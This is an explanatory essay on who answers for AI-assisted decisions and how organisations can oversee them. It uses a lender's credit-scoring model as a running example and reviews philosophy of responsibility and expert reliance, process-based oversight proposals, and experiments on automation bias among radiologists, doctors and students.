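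The second condition can fail even when somebody knows everything important. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know an autonomous weapon's limits but assume that military commanders are responsible for how it is used. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen at the lender. The vendor's data scientists may know that the training data included few self-employed borrowers, but consider loan approvals the lender's responsibility. The head of lending accepts responsibility for the approvals, but nobody has told her about the gap in the data.

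The tracing condition does not specify who should fill this gap. The lender could teach the head of lending about the model's limits, or it could make a validator who already knows them accountable to the board for approving the model. The condition may also require only that someone be "in a position to understand," in which case an owner who could find out by asking would meet it, provided the vendor would answer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore want designers not to make such inquiries unduly difficult.

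They also consider the suggestion that commanders keep enough control over autonomous weapons by following NATO's targeting procedures. They agree that a person can be in control without directing each attack. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because an official duty to assess a weapon's reliability or its exposure to tampering does not make a general able to do it.

Organisations often deliberately divide the knowledge among several people. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical arrangement in which one person monitors the system's overall technical functions while clinicians judge individual outputs. This can work well, but the tracing condition also requires at least one of these people to accept that they answer for the system's effects.

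### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to people who absorb the blame when an automated system fails because they were the nearest human, even though they had limited power to control it. Blaming them protects the system's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred it from a tank that had stayed full, concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the operators had been working from misleading instruments and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters.

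Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots raised the aircraft's nose when he should have lowered it, which put the aircraft into a stall. Two of the three pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses, where they spent more time watching the systems than flying by hand. The manufacturer already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

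Some people conclude from such cases that organisations should give the human the knowledge and practice the role requires, while others conclude that organisations should stop giving the role to someone who cannot perform it. Elish reports that Google's self-driving car programme changed direction after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the "handoff problem", in which the car does nearly all the driving and a person takes over in the hardest moments.

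The right conclusion depends on whether a well-informed person in the same position could have prevented the harm. The pilots of Flight 447 could still have recovered from the stall in the first minutes, so better preparation might have saved them. At Three Mile Island, training alone might have done less, because the instruments misled the operators. At the lender, the head of lending gets monthly figures and can switch the model off, which is a good reason to teach her what the figures mean. If the vendor hid its updates and her contract did not let her suspend the model, it would be unfair to name her as the accountable person, however much she knew. The lender should then either change the contract or name someone who can stop the model. If it named nobody, its board would again face the problem of many hands.

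Elish's examples concern people at the controls, and the lender's closest equivalents are its loan officers. The head of lending is more like the plant's managers than its operators. She could become a crumple zone for the vendor or the board, but she could also use her staff as one, by blaming them for not overriding scores they had no reason to doubt.

People may feel less responsible when they have no real choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. The screen showed six possible actions each time, but for some participants an AI system had blocked all except four, two or one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants left with one action felt less responsible, less knowledgeable and less of a cause of the crash than the others did. Those with two, four or six actions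 did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt.

The single-action group had also made the best decisions in the earlier rounds, because the system always left a correct action available. The safest design therefore left overseers feeling least responsible. Faas and colleagues measured feelings, which do not settle whether blame would be fair, and few participants probably had experience with drones. But the result is a reason to doubt that an owner whose only practical option is to approve will treat the decision as her own.

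### Blame for accepting the role

This argument may seem to reward ignorance, since the less an owner knows, the better her excuse. One objection is that a person is to blame for accepting a role she isn't competent to perform. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive.

In *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, Alvarez and Littlejohn report little disagreement that factual ignorance excuses people when it is not their own fault. Philosophers call ignorance that is a person's own fault "culpable ignorance". In the treadmill example, John might have thrown away the gym's instruction booklet unread. The head of lending might have skipped the vendor's briefing or signed the approval without opening the validation report. Her board could then hold her to account for that choice. UK financial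 regulators likewise do not accept a senior manager's lack of understanding as a defence.

The scope of the objection depends on when ignorance is a person's own fault. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes two rival views. Volitionists hold that people are culpable only if they were aware they ought to inform themselves better. Attributionists hold that they are culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern.

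The volitionist view leads to a regress. If the head of lending skipped the briefing without realising that it mattered, she is to blame for skipping it only if that further ignorance was also her fault. Her blame has to be traced back to something she did while fully aware that it was wrong. Such acts may be rare, and if they are, most ignorant wrongdoers have an excuse. Many philosophers find that hard to accept. Rudy argues in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* that the view relies on too narrow an idea of control.

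The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out other replies. William FitzPatrick holds that ignorant people can be culpable if their ignorance comes from faults such as laziness or overconfidence and others could reasonably have expected better of them. Neil Levy objects that people who do not see their own faults have no reason, from their point of view, to correct them. Alexander Guerrero argues that someone who is unsure whether an action is permissible can deserve blame for going ahead, even if the uncertainty is not her fault. His argument fits an owner who knows she does not understand the model but leaves it running.

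The disagreement matters less in practice when the appointment is formal. If the head of lending signs a document that requires her to learn the model's known limits or take advice on them, she cannot easily claim that she did not know she had to find out, so even a volitionist could blame her. But the directors who appointed her also made a choice, and they share the blame if they knew she lacked the background and gave her no time or training.

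The objection is right about blame, but blaming the head of lending does not make her a good decision-maker. A drunk driver can be fully to blame and still be unable to steer. If the board dismisses her over the 500 extra defaults, those borrowers have still defaulted, and a successor with the same background might accept the same answer from the vendor. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly want tracing to do more than identify a culprit after an accident. It also requires people in the chain who are able and motivated to prevent one.

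A defender of the objection can reply that the prospect of blame encourages people to prepare. Sterz and colleagues agree that people who feel accountable may pay more attention and try harder to understand their situation, but they warn that accountability can also have the opposite effect. If overseers have to file a report each time they override a system, and do not expect to have a good explanation, they may accept a doubtful output. An owner who could not justify switching off a model might leave it on for the same reason.

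### How much understanding, and whose?

The argument supports a fairly modest requirement. Someone who takes part in the decision must know what the system predicts, the main ways it may fail, what evidence would reveal a failure, and what each available action would do, but doesn't have to foresee individual errors.

*Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) describes the capacity for oversight as practical wisdom, "not narrow technical expertise", which enables people to pause, question and act with moral clarity. These habits are useful, but an owner also has to know which questions to ask.

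Someone else can hold much of this knowledge. A validator may be enough for a sound decision if he understands the model's limits, accepts that he is accountable for his advice and has enough influence to get the model stopped. The owner may be to blame even if she understands nothing about the model, provided it was her own fault that she accepted the role without that understanding.

Explaining the decision is harder to delegate. The head of lending can bring the validator to the board meeting to describe his tests, but he cannot explain why she found them sufficient or what result would have made her stop the model. To answer those questions, she has to know which failures the tests covered and which they left out.

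## Can good procedure take the place of expertise?

Many people answer for or judge work they could not do themselves. A transport minister answers to parliament for the safety of bridges but cannot calculate the load on one. A judge without medical training decides whether a surgeon was negligent. A hospital board may have to resign over deaths during surgery that none of its members could perform. Few people think this makes accountability empty, so a defender of process-based oversight can ask why the head of lending should have to understand a credit-scoring model.

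In *Authority*, Willard (1990) argues that public decision-makers cannot avoid depending on experts, and that requiring them to master complex fields does not solve this. A minister who learned structural engineering would still know nothing about rail signalling.

Procedure can make this dependence safer. American judges, for example, have to decide whether a jury may hear scientific testimony that they may not be able to evaluate themselves. According to *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), the governing test from 1923 to 1993 was whether the method behind the testimony was generally accepted in its field. The Supreme Court then recommended a combination of four criteria, including general acceptance and peer review. Both let the judge rely on what other scientists think of the method, so she does not have to repeat the science.

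### Why relying on experts can be reasonable

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) defends this kind of reliance, arguing that a person can have good reasons to believe something because she has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe it. The head of lending may not be able to follow the validator's statistics, but she can find out that he ran the tests, is trained to run them and has the respect of other specialists for his work. On Hardwig's view, her belief about the model is rational even though she has no evidence of her own. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, agrees that such dependence is important but rejects the idea that a person who relies on an expert has no evidence.

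Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five groups in different places then analysed the results. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given figure, so nobody could have been accountable for the result if that required understanding it fully.

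An accountable owner should defer to experts less than Hardwig recommends. He holds that a layperson may raise objections but must let the experts decide whether the objections are good. He makes an exception when an expert has an interest in the outcome, is acting in bad faith or is covering for colleagues. That exception covers the vendor, which has an interest in keeping its contract. Some decisions also can't be left to a statistician. The validator can estimate how many more borrowers will default if the lender keeps lending to self-employed people, but the head of lending has to decide how many extra defaults to accept.

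Hardwig also grants that when experts disagree, a layperson may have no way to choose between them and should suspend belief if she can. The head of lending can do that, but the model will keep scoring applicants in the meantime. A good process therefore has to give her reasons to trust the specialists and set out in advance what happens while she is unsure.

### How a process could carry the load

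The lender starts by agreeing thresholds before anything goes wrong. About 2,000 borrowers in the safest score band take out loans each month. If the model is right, about 1% of them, or 20 people, will be two payments behind six months later. The number varies by chance, so a statistician works out how often a sound model would reach each possible limit:

- With a limit of 25, the lender would have a false alarm about twice a year.
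- With a limit of 30, it would have one about every four years. If the true rate doubled to 2%, the count would still reach 30 in about 96% of months.

These figures assume that borrowers fall behind independently of each other. If a large employer closed and many borrowers lost their jobs at once, there would be more alarms. The head of lending does not have to do this calculation, but she and the board have to choose between more false alarms and slower warnings. They should choose early, because once the figures are bad, the vendor will want to explain them away, and she may want to as well if she has a lending target to meet.

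Next, before the lender uses the model, an independent validator tests it on the lender's own past loans, checks the results separately for groups such as the self-employed, and records any uses that the evidence does not support. He repeats the tests after each update from the vendor. His pay and promotion cannot depend on the head of lending, or he would have a reason to please her.

When the count reaches 30, or the validator reports a fault, the head of lending must respond in writing. She might have ten working days to accept each point and say what she will do, or reject it and say why, with a copy to the board. She can do this without knowing statistics, but "the vendor told me it was fine" looks like a weak reason in a written response, so she has an incentive to get a better answer before she signs. Her response also records her reasons in case the board or a regulator later asks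 for them.

At a higher limit, say 40, an automatic rule stops the lending software from approving anyone in the safest band on the score alone, and officers verify every income. A sound model would reach 40 by chance less than once in a thousand years. Both the head of lending and the validator have to sign before the restriction ends. Sterz and colleagues warned that overseers who must justify each override may let doubtful outputs pass. With a stop rule, the head of lending has to justify restarting the model rather than stopping it.

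Thresholds cover only what the lender has chosen to count, so staff also keep an incident log of each override, complaint and wrong figure, and what they did about it. An officer who meets one self-employed borrower in trouble can't tell from that case whether the problem is common, but the log may contain thirty such cases from different branches.

Finally, an outside auditor checks once a year that the other parts are working. The auditor samples the occasions when a count reached its limit, and checks that a written response followed and that the lender did what it had promised in that response. The auditor also looks for limits that someone raised shortly before the figures would have reached them, and reports to the board.

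Under this arrangement, the head of lending decides which trade-offs to accept, reads and responds to reports, and signs off. If she does this properly and the model still causes harm, she has a good defence against blame and can explain to her board what she did. But the quality of her decisions depends mostly on the people who calculated the limits and ran the tests.

### Moving the burden to the institution

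Many policies rely on a simpler procedure, in which a person checks the algorithm's output. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that these policies share two flaws.

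One flaw is that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. Green cites experiments in which people followed bad algorithmic advice and overrode good advice. He also thinks the task is unreasonable. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which can be harder than making the predictions.

The other flaw is that a human checker makes a faulty system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the score is useless if it never changes a sentence and has to be good enough for that purpose if it does.

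A human checker can also be blamed for the decisions of people with more power. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the vendors chose to put such a system into use, Green holds them more responsible than the officers.

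Green proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in a written report. It would first establish whether the use is acceptable at all, since Green thinks some uses, such as facial recognition by police, should be banned however accurate they become. It would then consider how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how far tests show that the algorithm can be trusted. The agency can rely mainly on the algorithm if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, and also in mixed cases unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

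An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would have to test the combination. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who will use the system. Once the system is in use, the agency would monitor it, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the agency's report before the system could be used. His example is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

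The lender could run this kind of test before buying the credit model. It could give its loan officers 500 old applications with known outcomes, half with the model's score and half without, and compare their decisions. If the officers did no better with the score, or approved bad loans because the score was high, the lender would find out before lending any money based on it. A private lender has no city council to approve the results, and its board is a weaker substitute because board members share the lender's interest in profit.

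Green's evidence is about people who judge individual outputs, so it applies to the loan officers more than to the head of lending. His proposal also requires someone senior to justify the purchase and defend the tests in public, which would be hard for an official who could not tell a good test from a bad one. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* shares some of his doubts about what policies assume about human judgement, but still considers human oversight a necessary safeguard.

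### Planning for fallible overseers

Institutions also consist of people who make mistakes and have interests of their own. Johann Laux, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, therefore recommends "institutionalised distrust". He takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that citizens can trust democracies partly because democracies build in distrust through regular elections, divided powers and courts that can overrule officials. Laux wants organisations to design AI oversight on the assumption that overseers, too, may lack competence or have the wrong incentives.

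He distinguishes overseers who can change a decision before it takes effect, such as the loan officers, from those who review decisions afterwards, such as auditors. He then proposes six principles, mainly for public bodies:

| Principle | What it requires | A possible version at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Reasons and evidence that the oversight works | The lender tests whether its officers catch wrong scores |
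| Periodical mandates | Reviewers serve for limited terms | The lender changes its outside auditor every few years |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide together | Three people must agree to lift a restriction |
| Limited competence of institutions | No reviewing body holds all the power | A second validator can challenge the first |
| Justiciability and accountability | People affected can appeal, and overseers can face consequences | A refused applicant can ask for a review |
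| Transparency | Outsiders can find out how the oversight works | The lender publishes the results of its tests |

The principles can conflict. Replacing an auditor after three years leaves less time to become friendly with the vendor, but also to learn how its models fail. Group decisions bring problems too. A draft of the EU's AI Act required two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, but Laux remarks that two are nearly always too few to gain from pooling their judgements. Larger groups can amplify their members' errors.

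Laux expects all the principles that apply to a given overseer to improve incentives, but he is less sure that they improve competence, and thinks rotation could reduce it. This limits the case for process. A rule that three people must sign will help if the head of lending is tempted to ignore a warning because she has a lending target, but not if none of the three understands the warning.

### When the vendor and the validator disagree

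Even a good process will sometimes leave the owner with two experts who disagree. The vendor says the model is sound. The validator says rising rents have made its scores too optimistic, and recommends verifying every income in the safest band.

Goldman, unlike Hardwig, thinks a novice has some basis for choosing between rival experts. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other ratings, interests and biases, and past record. The head of lending might find the following.

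| Evidence | The vendor | The validator | Who it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of debate | Cites the stability index, and has no answer when the validator objects that it ignores payments | Answers each of the vendor's points | The validator |
| Agreement | Names three other lenders who are happy with the model | Has support from an analyst who worked separately from the payment records | Depends on how the three lenders reached their view |
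| Credentials | Has several staff with doctorates in statistics | Has a professional qualification in credit risk | The vendor, slightly |
| Interests | Could lose the contract | Is paid the same either way, but would be criticised for missing a fault | The validator |
| Track record | Predicted last year's defaults well | Joined six months ago | The vendor, for now |

Goldman accepts that a novice often cannot assess an expert's premises. But if one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, the novice can treat this as a sign that the first has more expertise. The sign is unreliable because a well-coached speaker can sound better informed than he is, and the vendor's sales staff probably have more practice at sounding well informed than the validator does.

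The three satisfied lenders may add nothing at all. Suppose the vendor would call a sound model sound 90% of the time and a faulty model sound 45% of the time. Its endorsement is then twice as likely if the model is sound, so someone who started with even odds should move to 2 to 1. What a second opinion adds depends on this ratio:

P(second expert agrees | first endorses, model sound) ÷ P(second expert agrees | first endorses, model faulty)

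A lender that repeats the vendor's view will agree whether or not the model is sound, so the ratio is 1 and the odds that the model is sound stay at 2 to 1, however many such lenders there are. If another lender tested the model on its own loans and is three times as likely to agree when the model is sound as when it isn't, the odds rise to 6 to 1. The head of lending can tell the two kinds apart by asking each lender what it tested.

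A novice can often discover experts' interests more easily than the technical merits of their arguments. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of non-profit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of company-sponsored ones. But a whole profession can share a bias, and then agreement among its members will mislead the novice.

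Track record may be the best evidence. Goldman points out that anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Few people can calculate whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Loan forecasts work the same way. The head of lending can ask the vendor and the validator to write down how many of the safest-band loans made five months ago will be two payments behind next month. If the vendor writes 20 and the validator writes 40, she can find out which forecast was closer by counting the loans. One month's result could be luck, but she can repeat the exercise with the next month's loans.

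Meanwhile, she does not have to decide who is right. Verifying incomes for a few months takes staff time and annoys some applicants, but if the validator is right and she does nothing, the lender will make about 2,000 more loans a month on misleading scores. That is a good reason to take the validator's advice for now, even though the vendor does better on two of the five tests.

Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed", and using the tests well can take some of the expertise they are supposed to replace. The head of lending could tell that the vendor had not answered an objection only because she understood that missed payments were the issue. An owner who did not understand this might have heard two confident people using jargon and sided with the one who had a doctorate.

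### Objections to relying on process

Procedure cannot replace expertise entirely, because somebody has to set the thresholds. The limit of 30 came from a statistician who knew how much the count varies by chance, and a careless one might have proposed 60. Hardwig likewise holds that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. That person can be the statistician, and a second specialist can check the work. The head of lending only has to understand how many false alarms to expect from the limit and how bad things could get for the lender before the alarm goes off.

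A harder objection to answer is that a script covers only the faults its writers foresaw. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have met an accuracy threshold, because the fault was in what its developers had chosen to predict. At the lender, the language model that reads bank statements might start omitting payments from a new kind of gig-work app. If the fixed set of test files contained no such payments, no count would reach its limit.

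Defenders of process can add rules for surprises, such as giving any employee the right to request a pause, or having the validator spend part of his time looking for faults that nobody has listed. These rules help only if the people who use them understand the system well enough to recognise something strange. The rules also give those people a say in the particular decision, which is the moderate position described at the start. The head of lending has to take an unfamiliar complaint seriously even when all the scheduled figures are normal.

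Checks can also turn into ritual. The validator fills in the same template each quarter, the head of lending replies "noted", and the auditor confirms that she replied within ten days. All three have followed the procedure without thinking about the model. The accounting scholar Michael Power made this criticism of auditing in general. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) traces the spread of audits in Britain and North America since the early 1980s to political demands for accountability and control, and argues that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) outlines a model in which the audit trail helps to shape organisations. For example, loan officers who know that the log counts their overrides may stop making them.

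In an article for The Independent in the 1990s, Power wrote that organisations need audits, often very demanding ones, because fraud and waste tend to grow without strict outside checks. He objected that a narrow kind of audit had displaced other kinds of accountability, including local and face-to-face ones. The lender could follow his advice by having the validator question the head of lending in person before the board, where "noted" would not be an acceptable answer. She can also look for signs that validation has become a ritual, without any statistics. If two years of validation reports have not changed how the lender uses the model, either the model is unusually good or nobody is really testing it.

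Defenders of process can reply that all three objections show a need for expertise somewhere in the chain, but not necessarily in the owner. This reply is convincing for setting thresholds, but only partly convincing for unforeseen faults and empty rituals, because a specialist who notices the problem still has to persuade the person with the power to stop the system. The head of lending does not have to find the missing gig-work payments herself, but when the validator reports them to her, she has to understand why a model that has passed every test may still get incomes wrong.

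## Does technical knowledge help people catch AI errors?

Even with process-based oversight, someone still has to notice the faults that the rules don't cover. Researchers can test part of what that person needs to know by giving people advice from an AI system, making some of it wrong, and counting how often they accept the wrong advice.

The participants in these experiments may have any of four kinds of knowledge, which are easy to mix up.

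| Kind of knowledge | What the person knows | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Subject expertise | The work that the system does or supports | A loan officer sees that an income figure is too high for the job on the payslip |
| General AI literacy | How AI systems work and how they commonly fail | An officer knows that a language model can state a false figure fluently |
| Statistical skill | How to judge figures and tests | An analyst can work out whether 30 late payers could be chance |
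| System-specific knowledge | Where this particular system goes wrong | An officer knows that the model scores self-employed applicants badly |

The head of lending has plenty of subject expertise but, at the start, little AI literacy, statistical skill or knowledge of this model's record. A data scientist at another bank might have AI literacy and statistical skill but know nothing about how this model has performed for self-employed applicants.

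People can over-rely on an AI system by accepting wrong advice or under-rely on it by rejecting correct advice. A loan officer who ignored every score would never over-rely on the model, but the lender would get no benefit from it. Technical knowledge helps only if it makes people better at telling wrong advice from right, not just more suspicious, so an experiment has to measure both kinds of mistake.

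### Subject expertise

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of findings in breast images that doctors use to decide what to do next. Every mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, so the radiologists had reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

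| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, experience made a clear difference, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms. The effect sizes (r) ranged from 0.93 to 0.97, out of a maximum of 1. A manager who compared these radiologists on cases the system got right would have had little reason to prefer the experienced ones.

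The very experienced group had only five members. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures directly to clinical practice, because the researchers simulated the system. Since every mammogram came with a suggestion, the study doesn't show how well the radiologists would have read the same 12 mammograms without one.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, once with AI markings and once without. On some scans, the AI had wrongly marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel. The inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the markings, but in only 7 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for the moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for the very experienced ones. The false markings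 seem not to have swayed the very experienced readers, but the study had too few readers to establish that experience always protects people.

Experience may help less when the AI misses something. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the median share of cancers that the radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. An expert can examine a false marking and dismiss it, but her expertise helps little with a cancer she barely looked at. A loan officer who sees a score indicating very low risk may likewise skim the rest of the file.

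People can also recognise a problem correctly and still let a wrong AI estimate change what they do about it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested residents (doctors in specialist training) on breast images with AI risk estimates. Wrong estimates did not significantly reduce the residents' accuracy in choosing a BI-RADS category, but did worsen their decisions about management (treatment and follow-up). In 19.4% of the cases where residents chose the right category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations.

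This result is relevant to an accountable owner because her job is to decide what to do. But she has more authority than a trainee doctor, so she may find it easier to disagree.

Expertise gave a smaller advantage in a study of teaching. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared the tutoring decisions of tutors and members of the public recruited online through Prolific. When the AI gave only a label and the label was wrong, the tutors were also wrong 66.0% of the time and the public 75.5%, a gap of a little under half a standard deviation. The two groups did not differ significantly without AI suggestions, so the tutors may have been better at resisting bad advice without being much better at the task.

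In all of these studies, subject experts could check the output against their own knowledge. A radiologist, for example, can read a scan without help. The lender's officers are less able to do this. They can compare an income figure with a payslip, but they can't tell from the file whether an applicant will repay.

### General AI literacy

Many organisations respond to automation bias by sending staff on a course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 of 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate their output critically.

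Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. About 70% of them consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the altered ones averaged about 28 points.

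The trial is strong evidence that 20 hours of training does not make doctors immune to AI errors. It cannot show whether the training helped, because both groups had taken the course and untrained doctors might have done worse.

A much smaller experiment did vary what participants were taught. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles with answers from ChatGPT, four of them wrong. Beforehand, 19 students read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well, which took about four minutes. The other 17 read only a shorter, general introduction.

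The students who had read about ChatGPT's limitations accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance (d = −0.25, or a quarter of a standard deviation). But they also rejected 36.8% of the correct answers, compared with 19.1%, and that difference was significant (d = 0.78). Averaged over correct and wrong answers, they made the right choice about 57% of the time, and the other group about 62%.

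Suppose the lender's officers behaved like these students. Out of 1,000 applications, 50 have a seriously wrong score.

| | Wrong scores rejected (of 50) | Correct scores rejected (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the text | About 22 | About 182 |
| With the text | About 26 | About 350 |

The officers would catch about four more wrong scores and reject about 168 more correct ones. This estimate applies results from school students to loan officers, and the difference behind the four extra catches was not statistically significant. But when errors are rare and training only makes people more suspicious, most of the extra outputs they reject will be correct.

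Thinking for longer was associated with a similar pattern in the experiment. Students who spent more time on wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but students who spent more time on correct answers rejected more of them. These are correlations, and students may have spent longer on answers they already distrusted. The text may also have taught the wrong things. Students who read it felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more so about its limitations.

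Longer or more practical teaching may work better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), middle-school students used a language model on science tasks. According to AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI*, 76 of the 116 students first attended a two-hour workshop on how such models work, why they fail, and habits such as adding context and asking follow-up questions. Among the trained students, 59% asked follow-up questions, compared with 28% of the others. The trained students also judged more accurately whether the answers were correct. The gains were modest. Students' confidence with AI did not predict how well they used it.

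The length of the course cannot be the whole explanation, because Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a text of about five minutes reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also cite Horowitz and Kahn, who found, also in 2023, that people with more background knowledge of AI tended to make fewer mistakes of both kinds. Puppart and Aru studied only 36 students, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

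Knowing more about AI might even make people overconfident. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. On average, they answered 13.0 correctly but believed they had answered 16.5. Those who afterwards rated their own technical understanding of AI higher had overestimated their scores by more, with a correlation of 0.21.

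The data are too weak to support the summary that Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, gives in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". A correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Participants also rated their own understanding, so people who think well of themselves would tend to score high on both understanding and overestimation. Their ratings for critical appraisal and practical use of AI did not correlate significantly with overestimation.

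A second study by Fernandes and colleagues also casts doubt on the idea that ChatGPT caused the overconfidence. Its 452 participants could earn a bonus for assessing their own performance accurately. People with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 problems, and people without it by 3.9.

In the first study, people who rated their technical understanding highly did not solve significantly more problems, and they were not significantly better at sensing which of their answers were wrong. Almost everyone was poor at this. Given one correct answer and one wrong answer, the average participant was more confident in the correct one about 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Knowing how a language model works doesn't help people who don't stop to use that knowledge, and 145 of the 246 participants described relying on the chatbot heavily, for example by pasting in the question without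 examining the answer.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that awareness alone may do little to reduce automation bias, because technical, psychological, social and normative factors can all contribute to it and affect one another. A loan officer who has taken a course on automation bias, for example, may still have only four minutes per file and a supervisor who questions every override.

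### Statistical skill and explanations

The effect of statistical skill is harder to isolate, because people who have it usually know something about AI as well. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, in which clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than clinicians who were "extremely familiar". The clinicians who knew more about machine learning may have caught more errors, or they may have rejected more good advice. Familiarity with machine learning also doesn't guarantee that a clinician can read a table of error rates.

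Explanations are meant to show people without technical training some of what a specialist would see. The lender's model might list the inputs that lowered an applicant's score, so an officer could notice if one was wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations in a preregistered experiment. The AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials. Some participants saw only an overall recommendation. Others also saw a separate recommendation for each type of data the system used, an explanation, or both.

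| What participants saw | How often they rightly accepted or rejected the advice |
|---|---|
| Overall recommendation only | 61.8% |
| With a recommendation for each type of data | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 63.9% |
| With both | 66.9% |

The extra information seems to have improved people's scores. Those who saw it accepted more of the AI's advice, both correct and incorrect, and most of the advice was correct. The improvement did not come from catching more errors, and if the AI had been wrong most of the time, accepting more of its advice would have lowered their scores.

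Across the whole experiment, participants rejected correct advice from the AI in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Because three-quarters of the advice was correct, they rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. They had only a limited ability to tell the two apart. A participant who accepted all the advice would have been right 75% of the time, more often than the average participant in any group.

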